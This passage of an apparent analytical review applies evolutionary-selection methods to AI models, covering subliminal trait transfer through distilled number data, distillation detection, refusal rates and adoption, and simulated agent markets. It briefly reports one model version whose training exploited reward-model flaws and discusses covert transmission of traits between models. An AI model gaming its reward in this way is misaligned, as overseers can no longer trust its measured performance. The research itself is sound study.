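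Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Feng and colleagues review several proposals. One is that making "owl" more probable also makes certain numbers more probable. Another is that the signal lies in the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that the student learns an internal direction that has the same effect as the teacher's prompt. Tang and colleagues tested how much the frequencies of individual numbers matter by replacing the numbers in a neutral model's sequences with random draws at the biased teacher's frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, so the main carrier of the bias may differ between models.

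### Chains of students

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through three chains of ten students each. Each student was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, trained only on numbers generated by the model before it. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6 percent and the tenth in 21.1 percent. The untreated model mentioned them in none of 300 answers.

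If control students would also have scored zero, the first link had a transmission rate of 0.556. Ten links at that rate would leave 0.3 percent of the original preference, but the nine later links retained about 90 percent each, on average. One possible reason is that the teachers had learned from text about owls and the students only from numbers. The first student would then lose whatever part of the preference numbers can't transmit, and later students would lose less. Assuming that every link has the rate measured for one, as in the flattery example, can badly underestimate how much of a trait survives a chain.

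These chains may not be typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting teachers because an unusually large fraction of their outputs passed the filter. For two of the eight teachers they measured, the filter removed about 98 percent of outputs, leaving little for a student to learn from. The preference also depended on the system prompt. Without it, the tenth students never mentioned owls, although their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction.

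### Biases in synthetic data

Developers also train models on synthetic text that shows a trait openly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on 3,600 examples, up to half of which were biographies the model had written under prompts that introduced gender bias. The model then became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. The bias grew over repeated rounds of training, whereas the owl preference in Vo and colleagues' experiment faded. Because the model learned from its own output, this experiment provides little evidence about transmission between lineages. It also doesn't give a transmission rate, since the differences in accuracy aren't on the same scale as the bias in the biographies.

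*Cyborg Data* (2025) comes closer to the standard design. Its teacher model graded school essays more strictly than human graders, and student models trained on more of the teacher's grades showed a larger negative bias for each demographic group. Student models trained only on human grades can serve as controls. By contrast, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) concludes that synthetic data may reinforce a bias but would probably not cause significant problems. It is a case study of one kind of bias in a language-inference task, so the result may not extend to other biases or tasks.

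### Declared teachers and accusations

Outside these experiments, analysts first have to find out which model taught which. Some developers name the teacher model. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model, with its declared teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used all the teacher's types of action but varied them less. Without a control, we can't tell how much of this behavior came from Claude, because any model trained to use the same tools might act similarly.

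A dataset card, the page that describes a dataset, can also name the teacher, the model that wrote its examples. If ten developers each say they trained a model on the dataset, an analyst can link all ten models to that teacher. But the links show only that the models were exposed to the teacher's outputs, and many developers don't disclose their training data.

For undeclared distillation, the main public evidence is accusations by the owners of the teacher models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies had over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and similar records, which are better evidence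 of who used Claude than a resemblance between models. But outsiders can't check these records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and cites the campaigns to support export controls.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives later figures from Anthropic, which attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot from May through July 2026, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. China's Ministry of Commerce called similar claims by US agencies "groundless and legally unsound". OpenAI has also linked part of a campaign involving more than 15,000 users to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has previously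 denied developing its models through distillation.

Even accurate logs would show only that someone queried the teacher, not which answers a developer used in training or what the student learned from them. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions. A student trained on such replies would acquire behavior that DeepSeek had requested and that Claude might not normally show. The campaigns Anthropic describes mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, so it is plausible, as Anthropic argues, that the resulting models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. Transmission would then be high for coding and low for refusals.

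Logs also don't show some uses of a model's outputs, because developers can buy other people's conversations with the model, as Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. In a letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI describes pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and preference training. A student model trained this way may have several partial teachers, and the number of exchanges with each teacher is a poor measure of that teacher's influence.

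### Inferring distillation from outputs

Some researchers try to detect distillation by testing the models. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained one group of models on a teacher's reasoning and another only on reference answers. They measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. In a small preliminary study, the test caught every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. At that level, screening 1,000 models of which 10 were distilled would produce about 20 false alarms. The real number could be higher, because the models trained only on reference answers had never learned from any model's reasoning. A suspect distilled from a different teacher might resemble this teacher more than those models do, and so be flagged by mistake.

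Shared web data can cause false positives too. People post chatbot conversations online, so a model trained on web text can pick up another model's phrases without its developer querying that model. Shared benchmarks are another cause. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies questions from a model's distillation data by looking for answers in which the model gives many words a probability close to 1. But a model might produce the same pattern if it was trained on the same public questions with solutions written by people. Two companies that reward short, correct code in training can also end up with models that write similar code.

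Models released before the suspected teacher provide a partial check, because they can't have learned from it. Their similarity to the teacher shows how much resemblance arises without distillation, though newer models may be more alike just because companies' methods have converged. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) instead relies on models' tendency to predict their training examples better than other text. A teacher's owner can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Vo and colleagues cite work in which such a pattern survived in a student and was detected by a purpose-built test. Convergent training is very unlikely to reproduce an arbitrary pattern, but the student could still have picked it up from watermarked text on the web.

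### Use, acquisition and spread

The number of developers who use a teacher doesn't determine how far its traits spread. That also depends on how much of a trait each student acquires and how many people use the students. One student changes the population's average trait, compared with what it would have been without distillation, by

student's share × transmission rate × (teacher − control student)

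In this invented example, both teachers score 0.40 above their control students.

| | Teacher X | Teacher Y |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 20 | 1 |
| Transmission rate | 0.05 | 0.375 |
| Students' combined share of use | 2% | 10% |
| Change in the average trait | 0.0004 | 0.015 |

Teacher X has 20 times as many students, but teacher Y changes the average almost 40 times as much.

Each factor needs its own data. Company logs and dataset cards can help count students, and usage records can give the students' shares. Measuring transmission rates requires controlled experiments, which so far have mostly tested animal preferences in small models. Anthropic's count of exchanges with Moonshot is therefore weak evidence of how far Claude's traits have spread. To measure how much of a trait Moonshot's models acquired from Claude, someone would have to train the same models without Claude's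 outputs, and only Moonshot has the data and training recipe to do that.

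## Finding out which trait is being selected

When one model gains on another, all its traits spread together, even if users responded to only one of them. Biologists have the same problem with animals whose traits are correlated, and many use a method that Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed in 1983.

### The Lande–Arnold regression

The method is a multiple regression of relative fitness on several traits at once. With three traits, the equation is

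w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + ε

Here w is a model's relative fitness, for example its share at the end of a quarter divided by its share at the start. Each z is a trait, standardized by subtracting the population mean and dividing by the population standard deviation. α is the intercept and ε is the part of w that the traits don't explain. Each β is a selection gradient, which gives the direction and strength of selection on the corresponding trait with the other traits held fixed.

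Regressing fitness on one trait alone gives the selection differential, which includes both direct selection on that trait and indirect selection through correlated traits. The differential is the covariance term of the Price equation, measured in standard deviations of the trait. *Reproductive success of captively bred and naturally spawned Chinook salmon* reports selection differentials for the salmon's body size and arrival date.

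In an invented population of AI models, capability correlates with price at 0.6 and with refusal rate at 0.5, and price correlates with refusal rate at 0.4.

| Trait | Gradient | Contribution of the other two traits | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.40 | −0.17 | +0.23 |
| Price | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Refusal rate | −0.10 | +0.12 | +0.02 |

Each contribution is calculated by multiplying every other trait's gradient by its correlation with the trait in question, then adding the results. For refusal, this is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.4 × (−0.20) = 0.12. If refusal rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a model that refuses 15 points more than an equally capable and equally expensive rival has a relative fitness 0.10 lower. The average refusal rate still rises slightly, because capable models tend to refuse more and users want capability. Users will encounter this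 overall change, which the differential describes, but what a developer would gain or lose by changing refusals alone is given by the gradient.

The salmon study standardized traits separately for each sex and season. Traits of AI models need similar standardization because capability rises from one release to the next. Comparing each model only with others on sale in the same quarter prevents the general trend from looking like selection.

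Gradients can also help predict the next generation. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses Lande's equation, Δz = Gβ, which multiplies the gradients (β) by a table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances (G) to give the change in each trait (Δz). Suppose refusal has a heritable variance of 0.5, a heritable covariance of 0.3 with capability and one of 0.1 with price. The direct response is 0.5 × (−0.10) = −0.05, and the indirect response is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × (−0.20) = +0.10. Refusal therefore rises by 0.05 standard deviations, although users dislike it. Including price is reasonable because prices also persist within model families. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet cost the same (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). But G can change suddenly if a developer finds a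 way to raise capability without adding refusals, so the prediction is less reliable for AI models than for flowers.

A straight line also misses preferences for a middle value. For example, users might avoid both a model that refuses constantly and one that never refuses. Adding squared traits to the regression captures such preferences, and *Estimating the relationship between fitness and metabolic rate* notes that analysts must double the squared terms' coefficients to get the quadratic gradients. A negative quadratic gradient with no linear gradient indicates stabilizing selection, which keeps a trait near its current average.

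### Correlated and missing traits

Traits that nearly always occur together are hard for the regression to separate. The variance of an estimated gradient is multiplied by 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the fraction of the trait's variation that the other traits explain. If two traits have a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so the margin of error is 2.3 times as wide, and an analyst would need about 5.3 times as many independent models for the same precision. In the invented example, the factor is at most 1.8. *Selection for fewer, water- and carbon-conservative needles in black spruce trees* found a factor below 2.3 for all ten traits it checked, under a conservative limit of 3. If nearly all capable AI models are also cautious, adding a few that are capable but seldom refuse will help more than adding dozens of typical ones.

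Leaving out a correlated trait causes a different error. If the regression in the example left out capability, it would give refusal a gradient of +0.02 instead of −0.10, and the analyst would get the direction of selection wrong. For this reason, *Water availability as an agent of selection in introduced populations*, a study of a small flowering plant, included the number of basal branches in its analysis of flowering time.

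Adding every available measurement to the regression can also hide a trait's effect. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* considers an animal whose leg length affects its running speed, which affects its escape from predators. If the regression included speed, leg length would have a gradient of zero, even though longer legs help the animal survive. Similarly, if refusals drive users away by making them dissatisfied, including users' satisfaction ratings would hold satisfaction fixed and remove the effect the analyst wants to measure.

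### Thousands of models, a dozen firms

The large number of models on a hub may not overcome these problems, because models from the same firm share its brand, training methods and sales channels. If twelve firms are the independent units, a correlation between a trait and fitness must exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 percent level, which means the trait would have to explain about a third of the variation in fitness. With two other traits in the regression, the threshold rises to about 0.63. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of twelve firms would detect it only about 15 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 85 firms.

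OpenRouter had models from 85 creators by December 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. But Google and Anthropic together accounted for more than half of its usage until September, so the many small creators provide little evidence about what most customers want.

Derived models have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 models descend from one base and their fitness values have a correlation of 0.5 because of that shared origin. They would provide as much information about the family's average fitness as 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.5), or about two, independent models. Twelve such families, with 12,000 models in total, would be equivalent to about 24 independent models.

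Phylogenetic comparative methods deal with this problem among species. In the method of independent contrasts, which Joseph Felsenstein published in 1985, the analyst compares differences between relatives, because each difference reflects only changes after the two lines split. The analyst then divides each difference by the square root of the pair's distance on the family tree, which puts all the differences on the same scale. The following example uses four invented models from two families.

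| Model | Base | Refusal rate | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 50% | 1.6 |
| A2 | A | 60% | 1.4 |
| B1 | B | 10% | 0.6 |
| B2 | B | 20% | 0.4 |

In an ordinary regression, fitness rises by 0.022 for each percentage point of refusal, with a correlation of 0.90. Yet within each family, the model that refuses 10 percentage points more has a fitness 0.2 lower. The positive slope comes entirely from the difference between the families, and base A could have succeeded for many reasons other than refusal.

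Suppose siblings are 2 units apart on the tree and the families are 16 units apart. The analyst divides the two differences between siblings by √2 and the difference between the families by 4. A line fitted through zero to these three contrasts has a slope of 0.0025, about a ninth of the original slope. A real analysis would need many more than three contrasts.

The method assumes that traits change at random along the branches. This is doubtful on Hugging Face, where Laufer and colleagues found that siblings often change in the same direction. The method also needs a tree, and merged models don't fit on one. Generalized least squares can handle models with two parents because it lets the analyst specify how closely each pair of models should resemble each other. A simpler option is to add a random effect for each base model, as the spruce study did for each place of origin. Another option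 is to treat each family as the unit of analysis, as *Within- and between-population comparisons suggest independently acting selection maintaining parallel clines* did with Scots pines.

### Brands, defaults and invisible benchmarks

Even with a correct family tree, a model's popularity can reflect advantages unrelated to its behavior. *Demand for LLMs* gives an example from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent on a coding benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent, yet Claude remained more popular on OpenRouter. The paper suggests Claude may have had qualities the benchmark didn't measure, a stronger brand, or better integration with coding tools. A regression that controlled for price and benchmark scores would attribute Claude's advantage to any other measured trait that happened to distinguish it, such as its refusal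 rate.

Some of these influences can go into the regression as extra variables. An analyst can record whether a model is the default in a popular app, how much its developer spends on advertising and how many tools support it. Surveys can help measure the influence of brand. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users how they choose platforms and judge providers' trustworthiness. The mix of users also matters. Borri and colleagues found that experienced OpenRouter users stay with a newly tried model longer than others do, so a model that attracts them will seem better at keeping its users.

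Users respond to the answers they get, and most never see a model's benchmark scores. If few customers send the kinds of requests in a safety benchmark, a model's refusal rate on it can't have much direct effect on adoption. Refusal rates can vary widely with the choice of requests, even within one company. In tests, the final version of a Meta chat model wrongly refused about 20 percent of harmless requests in internal testers' conversations but under 5 percent in ordinary users' conversations. An analyst studying adoption would need the figure for ordinary users.

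Popularity can also change the trait. A widely used model attracts attention from journalists and regulators, and its developer may respond by making it refuse more requests. The regression would then show an association between refusal and success even if refusals had not brought in any customers. Measuring traits before the growth period begins makes this error less likely.

### Blind preference tests

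Experiments avoid many of these problems, but they may measure preference, use or reproduction, and the choice can affect the result. *Sexually selected dichromatism in the hihi Notiomystis cincta* reports that the selection gradient for white ear tufts in males of this New Zealand bird was 0.25 when fitness was measured by number of mates, but only 0.04 when it was measured by offspring fledged. The standard errors were 0.10 and 0.13, so the difference might be due to chance, but a study that counted only mates would have reported clear selection on the tufts.

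Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, measures preference. Users pick the better of two answers to their prompt without knowing which models wrote them, which removes the influence of brand. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labeled answers and used it to search nearly 50,000 of these comparisons for refusals. Normal answers won 36 percent of the time, refusals for technical reasons 16 percent, and refusals on ethical grounds 8 percent. Ethical refusals did better when the prompt was highly sensitive or when the refusal was detailed and addressed the prompt.

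The penalty is large for each refused answer, but it lowers the overall win rate of a model that seldom refuses only slightly. If a model refused 5 more prompts in every 100, and each refusal lowered its chance of winning from 36 to 8 percent, its overall win rate would fall by 1.4 points. The true effect could differ, because nobody assigned refusals at random. Models that refuse often may also write worse answers, and prompts that provoke refusals differ from other prompts.

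Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from the same site to model whether users send risky prompts and which answer they choose. They found that proprietary models gave better answers and also refused more, similar to the correlation between capability and refusal in the invented example. Their model implies that strict proprietary models leave room for weaker open models to compete on risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same policy, proprietary models might gain share. The gradient on refusal therefore depends on how much rivals refuse, and may change when their policies do. The votes measure preference, and the market shares come from the researchers' model, not from observed use.

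The reward models that developers use to score answers during training also give some traits higher scores than others. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tests how five reward models and GPT-4o rate five ways of responding to a request, and compares their ratings with users' reactions. If a reward model gives high scores to a style of refusal that users dislike, training can spread that style while users' choices work against it. In the Price equation, the effect of training belongs to the change between parent and child, and the effect of users' choices belongs to selection.

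### Randomized assignment

A company can measure use directly by giving different models to randomly chosen users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests on Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new version, Meta typically gave the old and new models 10 percent of traffic each and compared them over seven days. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth (the average fraction of periods in which a user was active) and 19.4 percent in depth (the amount of engagement among active users).

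Randomization makes the two groups of users comparable when the test begins, but the depth measure partly undoes this because it counts only active users, and the model can affect who becomes active. Suppose 100 users would each send 10 messages to the old model. With the new model, they would send just as many, and 10 otherwise inactive users would send one message each. Depth would be 8 percent lower, although nobody would use the model less. Dividing total engagement by the number of users assigned to each group, whether active or not, would avoid this.

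The tests measure the effect of a whole version, not of a single trait. Over the project's 15 versions, preachy answers fell by 31 percent and answers with a positive tone rose by 33 percent, while false refusals in internal testers' conversations fell by about a quarter. Any of these changes, or none, could explain the gains. With eight versions, a trait's correlation with the change in engagement would have to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Matching up a few changes by eye is unreliable. For example, emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12, but version 11 raised depth by 18.2 percent and version 12 lowered it by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues attribute version 12's failure mainly to training that exploited flaws in the reward model.

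In a narrower test, letting the characters create images on request raised breadth by 1.7 percent over a text-only baseline. This is close to a selection gradient for a single feature, since the comparison changed little else. A similar test of refusals would compare two variants of one model that differ only in how often they refuse. If about 40 percent of users return after a month, detecting a difference of one percentage point with 80 percent power would take about 38,000 users in each group.

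An increase measured over one week isn't a selection coefficient either. It compares levels of use under two models, and the gap might close as the novelty wears off or widen as dissatisfied users leave. Users in these tests couldn't choose the other version or tell their friends to use it, so the results leave out much of how models spread.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a randomized sales experiment on 100 shopping sites. From May through September 2026, the researchers randomly assigned the sites' visitors to different AI agents or to none. One agent was Javo, which had been trained on commercial conversations, and another ran on a frontier model. Both appeared in the same chat window with the same greeting and used the same product data, so the comparison isolated the effect of the model. Before the experiment, the researchers tested their assignment system by comparing groups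 that got identical treatment. Two sites failed this test, fewer than the roughly five expected by chance at a 5 percent threshold.

That comparison measured conversion, meaning whether visitors bought something, rather than preference between models or use of a model. Conversion could affect adoption if shop owners choose agents by sales. A pushy agent could then spread even if shoppers disliked it. None of these experiments measured reproduction, which would require tracking whether developers built more successors from the winning models.

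### Price changes and new releases

When researchers can't randomize, they can look for changes in one trait that leave a model's other traits the same. Demirer and colleagues did this with the prices of open models on OpenRouter, where several companies host the same model. They estimated the effect of price on daily tokens in three ways, each time controlling for speed, response delay and the amount of text the host accepts.

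| Comparison | Change in tokens when price is 1 percent higher |
|---|---|
| All models and hosts on the same date | −0.55 percent |
| Hosts of the same model | −1.08 percent |
| Same model and date, allowing for lasting differences between hosts | −1.11 percent |

The first estimate is only half as large because better models cost more and attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. A gradient for refusal estimated across different models could be just as far off. OpenRouter's software often chooses the host, partly by price, so the later estimates may partly reflect the software's rules rather than customers' decisions. All three estimates measure use, not preference or reproduction.

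The first comparison also suggests that hosts that generate text 1 percent faster handle 0.40 percent fewer tokens. Customers are unlikely to prefer slow service, so a more plausible explanation is that heavy demand slows down hosts with limited capacity. Demirer and colleagues give this explanation for the same pattern in their third comparison.

New releases provide another kind of natural experiment. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as the new model gained, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, had grown without an obvious loss to any other popular model. These comparisons are valid only if nothing else affected use at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues say that randomly assigning access to models would have been ideal, but they had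 no such experiment.

Comparing successive models from one developer is particularly useful because the brand stays the same. Many customers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet was released at the same price, so neither brand nor price explains their choice. They may have preferred the older model's behavior, or they may not have wanted to test their software again.

### Outages, retirements and defaults

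An outage can help separate preference from habit because users have to try other models. If most return after a day-long outage, they probably prefer the original model or have built their work around it. If many stay away, they had been using it out of habit. The models people use during the outage also show which ones they consider the closest substitutes. Outages caused by a power failure are better for this purpose than those caused by heavy demand, because heavy demand may coincide with a promotion or a new release.

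When a developer withdraws a model, all its users must choose another and cannot return, so the analyst can compare the traits of the models they move to. For example, if former users of a chatty model mostly skip its official successor and choose other chatty models, conversational style probably mattered to them. Automatic redirection can hide these preferences, so the useful data come from customers who change the model name themselves.

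Changes of default show how much distribution affects a model's share of use. Suppose an app switches its preset model from X to Y, and Y's share of the app's use rises from 10 to 70 percent within a week. The log-odds of Y's share rise by 3.0, although neither model has changed. The other 30 percent of use comes from people who changed the setting or had already chosen another model, and their choices are better evidence of the models' traits. If the app changes the default in some countries before others, an analyst can compare the two groups on the same dates. The same comparison can test the effect of a trait such as tone if the app switches the default between two versions of one model that differ only in that trait.

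All three designs measure use. To connect use with reproduction, an analyst would need to know whether developers put more resources into successors of the models that gained users.

### Spiro's ablation data

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, tried to measure the effects of changes to AI systems without any data on users. The paper uses ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or alter one part of a model and measure the change in its performance. Spiro collected 935 of these experiments from 161 papers and treated each change in performance as a fitness effect. Of the 568 major ablations, which removed a whole component, 68 percent were harmful, 19 percent neutral and 13 percent beneficial. Spiro concludes that the distribution has the same shape as in living organisms, where 1 to 6 percent of mutations are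 beneficial, and attributes the higher beneficial fraction in AI to engineers' directed search.

However, a component's effect on benchmark scores can differ from its effect on reproductive success. Removing a component might lower accuracy by 1 percent but halve the cost of running the model, so more people might adopt it. Most ablated models are built only for comparison in a paper, so they have no users or descendants. Researchers also usually remove components they expect to be useful, to show that their design needs them. It is therefore unsurprising that most removals lower scores, and the removals that raise scores are poor evidence of successful directed search.

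Even as a measure of performance, the effect depends on the metric. Spiro divides the change in score by the original score. If accuracy falls from 90 to 89 percent, the effect is −0.011. The same change recorded as an error rate is a rise from 10 to 11 percent, so the effect is +0.10, which would count as beneficial unless someone reversed the sign.

The comparison with biology is weaker than the reported matches suggest. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations only for a virus called VSV and an *E. coli* gene. For the other organisms, Spiro generated artificial data from published summaries, such as the fraction of harmful mutations and the estimated shape of a curve. The artificial data can't restore details that the summaries omitted, and the match partly depends on the curve chosen to fill them in. The fruit fly and yeast matched most closely in shape, and the data for both were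 generated this way.

Spiro also rescaled every distribution to the same average and spread before comparing shapes, so the fruit fly could be the closest match even though 52 percent of its mutations are harmful, compared with 68 percent of the ablations. Spiro puts more weight on a curve parameter that doesn't require the artificial samples. Spiro describes the AI value of 0.65 as within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is slightly above that range.

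The largest problem is a gap between two parts of the dataset. Spiro picked 140 experiments by hand from well-known papers, and none were beneficial. Claude Sonnet extracted the other 795, of which 15.3 percent were beneficial. Spiro says this is because the hand-picked experiments only removed components, while the machine-extracted ones included substitutions that could improve a model. But the headline figure of 13 percent covers only the 568 removals. If these include all 140 hand-picked experiments, about 74 of the other 428 must be beneficial, or 17 percent, so the gap is just as large when both groups contain only removals.

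The hand-picked and machine-extracted data may differ because famous papers report cleaner results than ordinary ones, or because the software misread tables or treated a higher error rate as an improvement. The hand-picked data alone are compatible with a true beneficial fraction of up to about 2 percent, which is within the biological range, so the claim that AI has a higher beneficial fraction than biology depends on the machine-extracted data. Rechecking a random sample of a few hundred extracted experiments by hand would show how many of the beneficial effects are real.

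The experiments aren't independent either, since each paper contributed about six on average, often on the same model. The reported range for the beneficial fraction, 10.4 to 15.8 percent, is about what we would expect if all 568 were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. To measure fitness with an ablation, a developer would have to release the full and reduced versions under equally unfamiliar names, at prices that reflect their running costs, and count the users and derived models each one gained.

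## Checking the methods where the answer is known

In *Fitness inference tested by in silico population genetics*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested two methods of estimating fitness on simulated populations whose fitness values they had set themselves. The methods had often given matching results for the coronavirus, but both could still have been wrong, and nobody knew the viruses' true fitness to check them against.

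Estimators for AI ecosystems need to be tested on populations whose rules we know. If a method can't recover the selection coefficient in such a population, we have little reason to trust it on a platform with unknown rules. The test population can be a simulation or a set of real AI systems in a market that an experimenter controls.

### An artificial market for AI agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a population of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem involving multiplication of five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer.

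Each agent started with 1,000 units. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free. In the token condition, each output token cost 1 unit and wrong answers were free. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new one took its place. The researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation" for the new agent. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had access to the payment rule, and the agents had no memory and got no feedback, so none of them could adapt on purpose.

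A third condition, the neutral control, had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and the parents of their replacements were also chosen at random. Copying and rewriting continued, but no prompt had an advantage. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 | Founding lineages left | Largest lineage's share |
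|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

In the token condition, accuracy collapsed even though agents were neither penalized for mistakes nor rewarded for correct answers. Prompts in that condition came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Claude multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out its working, so agents that used fewer tokens made more mistakes. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it.

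These data could also test the regression in "Finding out which trait is being selected". Accuracy did not affect anyone's balance in the token condition, so its selection gradient there should be about zero, while the gradient on token use should be negative. Pilgrim and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone can run this test.

### What the neutral control changes

In the accuracy condition, token use rose between the first and last rounds in all ten runs, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.016 after correction for the study's 12 tests). But token use also rose in the neutral populations, and the difference between the two conditions in the last round could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute the other three changes in the two markets to selection, but not this one. An observer without the neutral control could only compare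 the first round with the last, and would probably conclude that the accuracy market had selected for longer answers.

The control also changes the estimated strength of selection on accuracy. Neutral populations gained 29 percentage points, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. If rewriting had the same effect in the other two conditions, selection would account for only 28 of the 57 points gained in the accuracy condition. In the token condition, it would account for a fall of 56 points rather than the observed 27. An observer without the control would therefore have estimated selection at about twice its actual strength in the accuracy condition and about half in the token condition.

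This correction is uncertain. The neutral rise was not significant (corrected p = 0.117, uncorrected p = 0.039), so the ten runs are compatible with a large rewriting bias or with none. The neutral populations also had more replacements, 48 per run compared with about 19 in the accuracy condition. If each replacement had the same effect, rewriting would have added about 11 points in the accuracy condition, leaving about 46 to selection. A control with the same turnover as the market would give a better estimate.

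Lineage counts also need a neutral comparison. Every run began with 20 founders. In the neutral runs, drift alone reduced these to an average of 6.7 lineages, close to the six or so predicted by the standard formula for 48 random replacements among 20 individuals. The accuracy condition ended with an average of 5.1, which is therefore only weak evidence of selection. The evidence is much clearer in the token condition, which had nearly the same turnover as the neutral runs. In eight of its ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

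### Rewriting that looks like selection

Other experiments show that a language model's rewriting can push a population in one direction without selection. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had a Gemini model rewrite a small program 300 times in a row and kept every valid result. They ran 150 of these chains, using 50 differently worded instructions. In 87 percent of the chains, the program took fewer than 20 structural forms, so more than 93 percent of the rewrites in those chains repeated an earlier form. A conventional method that replaces random parts of the program produced about 143 forms per chain.

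Nothing in the experiment depended on whether the programs worked, so an observer who saw many separate lineages arrive at the same few forms could not infer from this that those forms worked best.

This effect varies widely with the instruction and the model. Chains instructed to make "a small mutation" averaged 1.7 structural forms, while those instructed to make "exploratory modifications" averaged 140. In a smaller comparison of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one form and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning as many as 225. A neutral control therefore has to use the same model and instruction as the population it is compared with. On a model hub, shared fine-tuning software may have a similar effect.

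### What the market experiment does not identify

The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows that selection occurred, but it leaves several parameters unknown. The two markets differ in fines for errors and charges for tokens, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Profitable agents survived longer and were more likely to become parents, and the results don't show how much each advantage contributed.

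The paper also doesn't report heritability. A population's accuracy could rise by 10 points because the chosen parents were 20 points above average and passed on half of their advantage, or because they were 50 points above average and passed on a fifth. The published records link each agent to its parent, so someone could estimate the slope of offspring on parent. Even with that estimate, the speed of change would partly reflect the researchers' choices, since they used a pilot to adjust the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds.

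### Two studies of cooperation

Such results are hard to interpret without a neutral control, as an earlier experiment shows. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which one player gives up some units and another receives twice as many. The six agents with the most units survived, and six new ones wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models. Cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but not reliably among Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents.

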